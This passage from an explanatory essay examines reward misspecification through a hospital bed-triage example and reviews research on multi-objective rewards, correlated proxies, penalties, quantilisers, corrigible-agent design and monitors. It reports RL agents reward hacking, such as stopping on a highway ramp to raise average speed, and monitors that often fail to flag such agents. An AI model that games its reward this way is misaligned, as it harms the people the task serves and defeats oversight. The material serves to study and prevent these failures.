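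The paper also models a test that tries to catch bad rewards by comparing them with people's judgements. People rate a finite number of states from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best, and a reward passes if it disagrees with them on no more than a set fraction of states. If people rate no state as perfect, a fully catastrophic reward can pass as soon as the test tolerates a single wrong state. In the paper's example, a system controls two railway switches. The reward matches people's ratings for three of the four settings but gives the highest rating to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. With sixty patients and thirty beds, there are about 118 quadrillion possible allocations, and one badly wrong rating among them would be enough to make the reward catastrophic.

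When the states form a continuous range, some catastrophic reward will pass the test, however strict it is, because the reward can have a narrow spike at the worst state and be nearly right elsewhere. Nobody has shown that training is likely to produce such a spike, and according to the paper, it isn't a natural shape for a reward. These theorems all show that bad rewards exist. Calculating how often they occur would require a probability distribution over the rewards that training might produce, and the paper doesn't have one.

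### Adding critical admissions to the recovery rate

The attribute model assumes the system measures every value correctly. In the triage example the measure itself was flawed, so adding a value there is a harder test of the proposal.

Under the original reward, 31.6 of the 60 patients recovered and no critical patient got a bed. Suppose the hospital notices this and adds a second term, the share of the 20 critical patients who are admitted. It combines the terms by linear weighting, with weight w on the recovery rate and 1 − w on the new term.

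Each admitted patient adds a fixed amount to this score, depending on how severe their condition is. If w is 0.75, a mild patient adds 0.75 × 0.98 ÷ 30, or 0.0245. A serious patient adds 0.0200 by the same calculation. A critical patient adds 0.0100 through the recovery rate and 0.25 ÷ 20, or 0.0125, through the new term, for a total of 0.0225. The order in which the system admits patients depends on w. At 0.75, it admits mild patients first, then critical patients, and has no beds left for serious ones.

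| Weight on recovery rate | Who gets the beds | Total recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.79 | 20 mild, 10 serious | 31.6 |
| 0.72 to 0.79 | 20 mild, 10 critical | 30.1 |
| Below 0.72 | 20 critical, 10 mild | 33.3 |

The second term helps a little if its weight is high enough. At middle weights, results are worse than without the term, because serious patients, who gain 50 points from a bed, lose their beds while mild patients stay where they are.

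No weight selects the better allocation, which admits 20 serious and 10 critical patients and in which 39.5 patients recover. Admitting 20 mild and 10 critical patients instead raises the recovery rate from 67% to 79% and gives the same share of critical patients a bed. The better allocation is therefore not on the frontier of these two measures, and no formula that rises with both can select it.

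Adding more terms of the same kind wouldn't help. The hospital could add the share of admitted patients free of severe pain, which is 95% for mild patients and 60% for serious ones in the earlier example. Replacing a serious patient with a mild one would then raise two of the three terms and leave the third unchanged. As long as a mild patient contributes at least as much to every term as a serious one, the best allocation will still score lower than one that admits more mild patients, however many terms there are.

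### Adding the benefit of a bed instead

Now suppose the second term is the average gain per bed, where a mild patient counts for 3 points, a serious one for 50 and a critical one for 35.

| Weight on recovery rate | Who gets the beds | Total recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.72 | 20 mild, 10 serious | 31.6 |
| 0.36 to 0.72 | 20 serious, 10 mild | 36.3 |
| Below 0.36 | 20 serious, 10 critical | 39.5 |

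This reward also has two terms, but it can select the best allocation. With equal weights, 36.3 people are saved under this reward and 33.3 under the reward with critical admissions, so what the added term measures matters more here than the number of terms.

The new term works so well because it contains the information that the recovery rate lacks. Total recoveries always equal 26, the number of patients who would recover with no beds, plus 30 times the average gain. If the hospital cares only about total recoveries, maximizing the average gain maximizes exactly what it wants, and including the recovery rate only distorts the reward. The best reward would then be the average gain alone.

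No hospital can observe this gain directly, but rough estimates might be enough. The hospital would have to overestimate the gain of mild patients by more than 32 points before it admitted them ahead of critical ones. If it wrongly ranked critical patients above serious ones, it would admit 20 critical and 10 serious patients, and 38 of the 60 would still recover.

### Why linear weighting jumps between extremes

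In both tables the allocation changes in large steps. Raising the weight on critical admissions from 0.1 to 0.2 has no effect. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the number of critical patients admitted from none to all 20, and raising it further has no effect. Adjusting the weight is therefore a poor way to get, say, 15 critical patients admitted. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a power station, where doubling the reward for electricity may not double the amount produced.

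The jumps happen because all patients in a group add the same amount to the score. If swapping one mild patient for a critical one raises the score, so does each further swap, until the hospital runs out of critical patients. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case for tasks with finitely many states and actions. The average results that a system can achieve form a flat-sided shape, and each corner of the shape belongs to a policy that never chooses at random. A linear score is always highest at some corner, so when the weights change, the system either stays at its corner or moves to a different one.

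The four-value ward avoids this problem because each extra point of a value uses more of the budget than the last. Its frontier therefore bulges outwards in a smooth curve, so a small change in the weights produces a small change in the levels.

Where a frontier bends inwards, linear weighting can never select some reasonable options. Suppose a ward has three protocols, each scored out of 100 for recovery and for comfort.

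| Protocol | Recovery | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 90 | 20 |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 |
| Gentle | 20 | 90 |

With equal weights, the aggressive and gentle protocols both score 55 and the balanced one scores 50. Any other weights raise either the aggressive or the gentle protocol above 55 and leave the balanced one at 50. The balanced protocol therefore never scores highest, even though neither of the others beats it on both values. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) give this as a main reason not to reduce several objectives to a weighted sum.

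The hospital could also toss a coin each day to choose between the aggressive and gentle protocols. Both values would then average 55, which looks better than the balanced protocol's 50. Whether it is better depends on whether the hospital judges the balance after averaging the scores or on each day separately. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these as the utility of average results and the average utility of results. Suppose utility is the lower of the two scores. The coin toss averages 55 on both scores, so the utility of its averages is 55. But each day one of the two scores is 20, so its average utility is 20. The balanced protocol gets 50 by either method. A patient who stays for one day gets only one protocol and doesn't benefit from the average, so the second calculation seems right for patients.

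### Floors, strict priority, maximin and diminishing returns

Other ways of combining values can select the balanced protocol. Each has its own faults.

If recovery and comfort each have a floor of 40, only the balanced protocol is left. On the four-value ward, rewarding recovery alone with floors of 4 under the other three values gives a utility of 19.2, the same as forbidding any change to those values. Giving recovery four times the weight instead gives 16.1. But the system gains nothing by exceeding a floor, so in practice the minimum tends to become the level that patients get. Floors can also be impossible to meet. For example, three floors of 6 would require 108 units, and the budget is 100.

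A floor also allows no exceptions, which may not be what anyone wants. Vamplew and colleagues, in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mining company that has promised deliveries to its customers. Treating the contracts as unbreakable would rule out a profitable gamble that the managers might accept, while treating a breach as a fixed fine would ignore the damage to the company's reputation. They suggest training a set of policies that assume different costs for that damage, so that the managers can compare the results before choosing.

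Dima and colleagues stop maximising altogether. Their system receives an acceptable range for each measure, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. It finds a policy whose average results fall within the ranges, and can use any remaining freedom to choose more cautious actions. This removes the pressure towards extremes, but meeting the ranges doesn't guarantee a good outcome if the measures are poor. Suppose the hospital asks for a recovery rate between 60% and 75% and at least half of the critical patients admitted. The best allocation meets both conditions, but so does admitting 16 mild and 14 critical patients, which results in about eight fewer recoveries.

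Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, ranks the values and uses a lower one only to break ties among the options that are best on the higher ones. It can select only the aggressive or the gentle protocol. In the triage example, all 184,756 ways to choose 10 critical patients out of 20 give the same total of 39.5 recoveries, so a hospital that put recoveries first and fair access second could use fairness to choose among them. In a real ward, one patient's estimated gain might be 35.1 points and another's 35.2. Exact ties would be so rare that fairness would almost never affect the choice.

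Strict priority works better when a system can completely satisfy the higher values. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses it to design systems that accept correction and shutdown. The design has five rewards, for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects on the world, and doing the assigned task. It sets their weights so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that the design is safe in a simple shutdown game, and that the chance of a violation stays bounded over many steps even if the system has learned each reward with some error.

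Maximin chooses the option whose worst score is highest. It picks the balanced protocol, which has a worst score of 50 against 20 for the others. On the triage ward, with the recovery rate and the share of critical patients admitted as the two scores, it admits 16 mild and 14 critical patients. The scores are then 70.9% and 70%, so they are almost perfectly balanced. Only 31.4 of the sixty patients recover, slightly fewer than under the original reward, and no serious patient gets a bed. (Swapping one mild patient for a serious one leaves the lower score at 70%, so maximin needs a tie-break. Comparing the higher scores rules out the swap.)

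The choice under maximin also depends on the units. If the ward records comfort out of 10 instead of 100, the lower scores of the aggressive, balanced and gentle protocols become 2, 5 and 9, and the choice switches to the gentle protocol even though no patient's experience has changed.

A method that allows for diminishing returns gives less credit for each further improvement in the same value. One version multiplies the scores together, so the balanced protocol gets 50 × 50 = 2,500 and the other two get 1,800. Changing the units doesn't alter this order. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes an equivalent formula, the Nash social welfare function, for balancing different people's interests. It also describes the generalised Gini function, which sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With two scores,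 the balanced protocol ranks first under this function if the lower score gets more than 57% of the weight.

Diminishing returns also make wrong weights less harmful. On the four-value ward, giving recovery four times the weight of the other values reduced utility to 16.1. With the same wrong weights, if the reward adds the square roots of the levels, recovery stops at 8.2 and utility ends at 18.1. If it adds their logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the levels, utility ends at 18.9.

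This kind of restraint requires at least two values. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues point out that a system with only one reward keeps maximising it even when each further unit is worth less, because it has nothing else to pursue. It would stop only if its utility fell once it had enough.

The table applies these methods to the triage ward. Each row shows how many of the sixty patients recover when the hospital combines the recovery rate with either of the two added measures.

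| Method | With share of critical patients admitted | With average gain per bed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| Maximise recovery rate, with a floor under the added measure | 30.1 (floor of 50%) | 38.2 (floor of 40 points) |
| Strict priority for the added measure | 33.3 | 39.5 |
| Maximin | 31.4 | 39.5 |
| Multiply the two scores | 33.3 | 38.2 |

The worst result with the average gain is better than the best result with critical admissions. Switching methods changes the total by about three patients in either column, and no method in the first column comes close to 39.5. Maximin's perfect score in the second column is partly luck, because a patient's gain from a bed is always smaller than the chance of recovery with one. The gain is therefore always the lower score, and the recovery rate has no effect on maximin's result.

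The result of 38.2 comes from admitting 4 mild, 20 serious and 6 critical patients, a mixture that linear weighting never selects. Here the mixture is worse than the extreme. Being able to reach more options helps only if the measures accurately reflect which options are good.

Linear weighting remains popular because it is easy to train with. A weighted sum combines several rewards into one, which ordinary reinforcement learning can add up step by step. Most other methods need the total for each value, since a single step doesn't show which value will be lowest at the end. A system trained with these other methods often has to track the rewards it has already collected as well as its current situation.

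### Whether one number is enough

These differences are part of a wider dispute about whether a single reward can express everything a system should do. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that maximising a reward, given as a single number, is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including knowledge, learning and perception. They accept that a system may have several objectives but hold that one number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk and to time. They regard methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases that a general method would also cover.

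Vamplew and colleagues reverse the argument about generality. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but a method for single rewards can't handle every list. For instance, a single-reward method can't find the balanced protocol by weighting the values, and no single number can represent strict priority between two quantities that vary continuously. In one of Silver and colleagues' own illustrations, a system rewarded for each round pebble it collects goes on to invent tools, recruit people and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues see a warning in this example, which they say closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity to make more paperclips.

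Hayes and colleagues favour multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps the rewards separate during training. The system can learn a set of policies, each best for a different balance of values, and people choose one after seeing what each achieves. If they change their minds, they can pick another policy without retraining the system. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a clutch controller that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the two objectives, and some of its policies were better than the first study's.

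Separate rewards also make decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that breaks a vase. With a single reward, the robot can report only that swerving would have lowered its score by 3.451, whereas separate rewards let it report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight.

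The mathematical disagreement matters less on a ward than it might seem, because a single number per allocation can express any complete ranking of a finite list of allocations, including strict priority. In the first triage table, every weight on the recovery rate below 0.72 gives the same result as always putting critical patients first. The practical case for separate rewards is stronger, because people can see a bad trade-off and correct it.

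However, keeping the rewards separate doesn't protect people from a bad measure. Suppose a committee has to choose between two allocations on the triage ward and sees both scores for each. The first has a recovery rate of 79% and the second 67%, and both admit half of the critical patients. Any sensible committee would choose the first, even though nine more people would die or remain ill than under the second.

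### Whether more values make alignment harder

Even a good set of values has a cost, because people have to explain each one to the system. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes. In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until their estimates of M different objectives are close enough. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

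M × N² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the largest difference they will tolerate. Doubling the number of values therefore doubles this minimum, however intelligent the agents are.

The proof is in an earlier version of the work, Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. Each agent has a private number, and the objective depends on the sum of these numbers. If one agent sends another t bits about its number, the chance that their estimates agree is at most 2ε × 2^t, where ε is the tolerance. For a 95% chance of agreement with a tolerance of 0.01, t must be at least 6. Each objective uses a separate range of numbers, so nothing the agents learn about one helps with the next, and the bits they must send add up across objectives.

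On these figures, a doctor and a system need to exchange at least 6 bits for one value and 30 for five, both trivial amounts. The true amount could be far higher, but a minimum that grows in proportion to the number of values is not a reason to reward only one. Real values are also related, so a doctor who explains why pain matters has already explained something about quality of life. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is intractable applies when the number of values is enormous, for instance if every possible situation needs its own objective. The recommendation that follows is to agree on a small set of values or rank them by priority.

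Training methods currently impose a tighter limit. Vamplew and colleagues report in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most studies use two to four. One widely used psychological theory of basic human values lists ten. A ward that rewarded five values, such as recovery, pain relief, dignity, later quality of life and fair access, would exceed the usual range.

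Nayebi also argues that some reward hacking is inevitable, because a system can meet more situations than people can check. People can check only a sample, which is likely to miss rare situations in which the system does great harm. If a treatment system makes a disastrous choice for one patient in 10,000 and doctors review 1,000 cases at random, there is a 90% chance that they never see it. The number of values has little to do with this problem, since scoring each of those cases on five values instead of one leaves that chance at 90%. Nayebi recommends concentrating the checks on the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

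## Experiments with agents in simulated environments

Doctors can check only a sample of a system's decisions, but researchers can score every decision in a simulation. They write the true objective, train an agent on a different reward, and calculate how much this lowers its score on the true objective. They can then repeat the experiment with a larger agent or a different reward, keeping everything else the same.

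However, the true objective in a simulation is also a formula. A simulated diabetic has a blood-glucose level and eats meals, but doesn't feel pain or have dignity. None of the agents described below has to choose which patients get a bed. The experiments can therefore show what agents do with a faulty reward, but not whether a hospital's list of values is complete.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, it sees daily test results and raises, lowers or maintains restrictions on a five-level scale. In the glucose simulator, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is River Raid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river.

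The researchers trained agents on nine faulty rewards and scored the agents on the true rewards. For each faulty reward, they varied the size of the agent's neural networks. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest.

| Simulator | Fault in the reward | Type | Did larger agents do worse on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
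| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| River Raid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
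| River Raid | Rewards survival with little shooting instead of points | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

Larger agents did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those, performance dropped suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different strategy. When the reward was average speed, small agents merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Tests on small agents would have given little warning of this change.

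Four of the nine rewards contained all the right values with the wrong weights. Only one of these four did more harm as agents grew, compared with four of the other five. This fits the four-value ward, where doubling the weight on recovery did less harm than leaving a value out. But nine cases is a small sample, and the result depends on how large the researchers made each error and what kind of optimisation pressure they increased. For example, the misweighted River Raid reward did no harm as agents grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell.

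The pandemic reward that ignored political consequences already balanced two values, public health and the economy. Larger agents did better on both by imposing restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the early restrictions were politically damaging, because people had to accept strict rules while they could see few signs of infection.

The glucose result depends on a debatable choice of true objective. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, so the true reward was the cost of care and the proxy was health risk. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the patient pays more overall if avoiding each visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units. Many doctors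 would call that agent a success. Reward hacking also occurred in later experiments with the same simulator that used health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. Agents can hack either measure at the expense of the other, and we can't use a simulator to determine which one people should care about.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could recognise bad agents without seeing the true reward, by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. In the pandemic simulator, one way of measuring the difference ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88% of the time. Another did so only 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. Every method they tried fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

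### Why a good correlation breaks

In most of these cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even in the behaviour of fully trained agents, so checking the correlation would not have revealed a problem.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a definition of reward hacking around this problem. It starts from a base policy, meaning an existing and reasonably trusted way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so that the designers would have been better off leaving things as they were. This definition is narrower than that of Skalse and colleagues, which makes nearly every proxy hackable.

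The triage ward shows how the correlation can hold under a base policy and then fail. Suppose doctors currently give the thirty beds to 1 mild, 19 serious and 10 critical patients, so that 39.0 of the sixty recover on average. Serious patients are more likely than critical ones to recover in a bed, and they gain more from having one, though the single mild patient is an exception to this pattern. Across the thirty beds, the correlation between a patient's chance of recovery and the gain from a bed is 0.44.

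A system that maximises the recovery rate then fills twenty beds with mild patients, the one group for which the relationship fails. Total recoveries fall to 31.6, below the doctors' 39.0, so this counts as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulators. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on a ramp, so their behaviour does not show that average speed is a bad measure in that situation.

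The correlation also depends on whose behaviour the designers look at. If the doctors gave ten beds to each group, the correlation would be −0.49, and the recovery rate wouldn't qualify as a proxy.

### Penalising departures from a trusted policy

If optimisation goes wrong by leading the system into situations that were rare before, one remedy is to penalise it for going there. Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to maximise

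proxy score − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. The last term, χ² (the chi-squared divergence), measures how far the new policy has moved. To calculate it for the ward, take each group's new share of the beds, square it, divide by its old share, add up the results and subtract 1. A group that the doctors rarely admitted has a small old share, so admitting many of its members makes χ² very large.

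On the ward, σ is 19.5 percentage points and r is 0.44. Admitting mild patients first would raise the recovery rate by 24.7 points, but the penalty would be 62 points, so the system doesn't do it. Giving one critical patient's bed to the twentieth serious patient raises the rate by 1.33 points, with a penalty of 1.25. The system makes this swap and then stops, which raises expected recoveries from 39.0 to 39.2. It doesn't reach the maximum of 39.5 because that would require sending the mild patient home, which would lower the recovery rate.

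Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a new policy's penalised score is higher than the base policy's, its true reward is higher too. The proof requires that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. The designers also need to know r, but without access to the true reward they can only estimate it.

The table shows their results in the two medical simulators. For each kind of penalty, it gives the result for the best version they found. All scores are true reward, so numbers closer to zero are better.

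| How the agent was trained | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| On the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| On the proxy, penalty for different decisions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| On the proxy, penalty for different situations and decisions overall | −47.6 | −10.24 |
| On the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, both agents did far more harm than the base policy. Penalising each decision for differing from the base policy's, the usual method for language models, prevented this harm but brought no real improvement. Such a penalty is weak because small differences add up. In the glucose simulator, an agent can give slightly less insulin than the base policy each time until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Penalising the agent based on the patient's resulting condition avoids this.

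With that stronger penalty, the glucose agent gained 86% of what it could have gained by training on the true reward, while the pandemic agent gained only 21%. Both figures are probably optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which a hospital couldn't do.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Laidlaw's penalty assumes one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has the required correlation with the proxy under the base policy. Any of these could be the true reward, so they train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever one gives it the lowest score. This max-min problem reduces to maximising the proxy minus a penalty much like Laidlaw's, but with a tighter guarantee. On the triage ward, both methods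 lead to the same single swap.

A second version is closer to the proposal to reward several values. It assumes that the designers know which values matter but not how much each one matters, and it trains the agent against the worst set of weights that fits the correlation. This should protect against getting the weights wrong, but it doesn't protect against leaving a value off the list.

The pandemic simulator tests whether rewarding several values prevents reward hacking. The proxy combines infections, the level of restrictions and how smoothly restrictions change. The true reward adds political cost to these three values, so the difference between the two scores shows how much political cost each agent caused.

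| Method | Score on the three rewarded values | Political cost | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.01 | 0 | −12.01 |
| Laidlaw's penalty | −10.61 | −2.23 | −12.84 |
| Laidlaw's penalty, better estimate of distance | −11.06 | 0 | −11.06 |
| Worst of all plausible rewards | −11.01 | 0 | −11.01 |
| Worst of all plausible weights | −5.93 | −3.97 | −9.90 |

The agent trained against the worst weights had the best true reward but also the highest political cost. It improved the three rewarded values by 6.08 and gave up 3.97 on the omitted one, politics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this pattern, although the overall result here was still an improvement. If the people of this simulated city cared twice as much about politics, the same policy would score −13.87, worse than the base policy.

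Laidlaw's method did worse here than the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition. The original experiments had found an improvement in the same simulator. Part of the difference may come from how accurately a separate neural network estimates the agent's distance from the base policy. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly, the political cost disappeared.

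In the glucose simulator, the worst-case method was clearly better only in the worst case. Its lowest plausible score was 1.7 standard deviations below the base policy's average, compared with 27.5 for Laidlaw's method. The two were nearly equal on the actual health measure, at −48,200 for the worst-case method and −49,700 for Laidlaw's, which reached −48,300 with the better distance estimate. Training took about 37 hours instead of 7, mostly because of that estimate.

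The worst-case method also needs a good guess for the correlation. In a simple test where a robot waters tomatoes, the base policy scored 5.96. When Liu and colleagues set the correlation between 0.2 and 0.6, the trained robot scored from 6.65 to 8.24. It scored only 0.13 when they set the correlation to 0.1, and at most 1.02 when they set it to 0.7 or higher. They chose the setting with the best worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

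The researchers didn't run the version with unknown weights on the glucose simulator. They explain that the simulator offers many health measures, and that choosing a sensible combination would require medical knowledge. Someone has to make that choice before any method can protect the weights, and it would be harder for a hospital.

### Discounting rewards that people disagree about

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, treats disagreement as a sign that a reward may be wrong. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value, and three simulated annotators rate the reward. In the main experiments, the agent divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus the spread of its own estimates plus the spread of the annotators' ratings. A trap valued at 4 with a total spread of 1 then counts as 2, while a goal valued at 10 with a total spread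 of 0.2 counts as 8.3.

The main test is a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 10 and three traps worth 4 each that are bad by the true reward. Over the last 100 rounds of training, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Agents trained with three established methods for making agents more cautious barely differed from the standard agent.

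But Singha's agent averaged a reward of only 1.23. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so an agent that walked straight to the goal would get about 8.2, and even one that took all 80 permitted steps to get there would get 2. The agent apparently learned to avoid the traps without reliably reaching the goal.

The test also gives the method a large hint. One of the simulated annotators is five times as inconsistent about traps as about anything else, so disagreement among the annotators shows where the traps are. The method doesn't depend entirely on this hint. When Singha removed the annotators in a smaller grid and kept only the agent's own uncertainty, trap visits rose to 4 from about 0, compared with 16.2 for the standard agent.

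Discounting for disagreement would do little for the triage ward. Doctors can agree completely that a mild patient has a 98% chance of recovering in a bed, and the records will confirm it. There is then nothing to discount, but the recovery rate is still the wrong measure. Several values might help if they reveal disagreement that a single value hides, for instance when one doctor rates an allocation highly for recovery and another rates it poorly for fairness.

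### Adding values or limiting optimisation

All three methods leave the reward incomplete and restrain the system instead. Two simpler restraints are stopping training early and preventing the system from always choosing the highest-scoring option.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often early stopping could help in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated thousands of small artificial tasks, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, and paired each true reward with proxies that ranged from nearly identical to unrelated. They then increased the optimisation pressure step by step. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. That percentage depends on the mixture of tasks and proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often a hospital's measure would fail.

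Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point in a space, defined by how often it takes each action in each situation, and all possible policies together fill a flat-sided shape. Each reward is a direction in this space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction, and if the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the policy hits a wall of the shape and has to slide along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's original direction, so training becomes more likely to lower the true reward as it continues.

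If the designers know that the proxy and the true reward are at most 30 degrees apart, the true reward must keep rising as long as the path stays within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping training before the path leaves this range prevents the true reward from falling. This stopping rule is cautious, so it can also end training that would have raised the true reward further.

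Stopping training early can matter more than rewarding additional values. On the four-value ward, an efficient system does not reduce the values omitted from its reward until the spare resources run out. The table compares stopping at that point with training to the end.

| Values in the reward | Utility if training stops when spare resources run out | Utility if training continues to the end |
|---|---|---|
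| One | 19.2 | 10 |
| Two | 19.7 | 14.1 |
| Three | 19.9 | 17.3 |
| Four | 20 | 20 |

A reward with one value and a well-chosen stopping point works better than a reward with three values and no stopping point. When the hospital stops in time, each extra value adds at most half a point.

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation in another way. It takes options from a trusted source, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from a top fraction instead of choosing the highest-ranked one. Suppose doctors draw up 100 plans for allocating the beds. Ninety-nine lead to about 39 recoveries, and one, which admits the mild cases first, leads to 31.6 but has the highest recovery rate. A system that maximises the rate always picks that plan. A quantiliser that picks from the top ten picks it a tenth of the time and averages 38.3 recoveries, and one that picks from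 the top fifty averages 38.9.

A quantiliser that picks from the top tenth can make any option at most ten times as likely as it was in the doctors' own list, so very rare disasters stay fairly rare. But it loses most of the benefit of a good proxy, since it often doesn't pick the best option. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilisers as an alternative to their penalty but didn't test them.

Restraining the agent also limits its performance in the pandemic simulator. In Laidlaw's experiments, the best penalised agent scored −10.24, while the agent trained on the true reward, which includes political cost at the correct weight, scored −2.65. The penalty kept the first agent close to a mediocre base policy, whereas the second could move far from that policy and still do well because its reward included political cost. If designers can measure an omitted value and know roughly how much weight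 to give it, adding it to the reward is much better than restraining the system.

Neither stopping training early nor adding more values of the same kind would fix the original triage reward. Starting from the doctors' allocation, the swap that raises the recovery rate most gives a critical patient's bed to a patient with a mild case. Each such swap loses 0.32 expected recoveries, so the true objective falls from the first step, and it would be best not to train on this reward at all.

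## Treatment policies learned from patient records

Hospital records show what doctors did and what happened to their patients, so a system can learn a treatment policy from past cases without experimenting on patients. Researchers have tried this most often with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, if blood pressure stays too low, drugs called vasopressors that raise it. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the right balance between the two is still debated. A sepsis policy chooses doses for one patient at a time instead of allocating beds, but its designers, like those of a triage system, have to decide what to reward.

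### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the best-known system of this kind from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They took up to 72 hours of each record, divided it into four-hour steps, and sorted patients' measurements at each step into 750 groups, or states. The two treatments had five dose levels each, which gave 25 possible combinations. The researchers counted how often patients in each state moved to each of the other states, left hospital or died after each combination. From these counts, the system calculated which combination would earn the most reward on average if it also chose well at every later step.

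The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. For a second American database, the researchers had to use survival in hospital instead. They estimated the policy's value there at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

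The estimate seems too good. With these rewards, a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% of those in the second database died in hospital. For it to be right, better doses of two existing treatments would have had to prevent more than half the deaths, even though new sepsis treatments had failed for more than a decade.

### Judging a policy without trying it

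The estimate came from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy to predict the results of another. A common method, importance sampling, weights each past patient by the probability of their treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

Suppose the triage ward's records come from doctors who gave beds to 1 mild, 19 serious and 10 critical patients. The hospital wants to know what the recovery rate would be if it admitted 20 mild and 10 serious patients instead. To estimate it, the hospital weights the one mild patient by 20, each serious patient by 10/19 and each critical patient by 0. If outcomes are average, the weighted recoveries are 19.6 among mild patients and 8 among serious patients, a recovery rate of 92% across 30 beds.

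This answer is exactly right, but the new policy would still reduce total recoveries from 39.0 to 31.6. The evaluation uses the reward's score for each patient's outcome and changes only the weights, so it can't show that the hospital chose the wrong measure.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether the one mild patient recovers. If 80% of the serious patients recover as expected, the estimate is 93% with that recovery and 27% without it.

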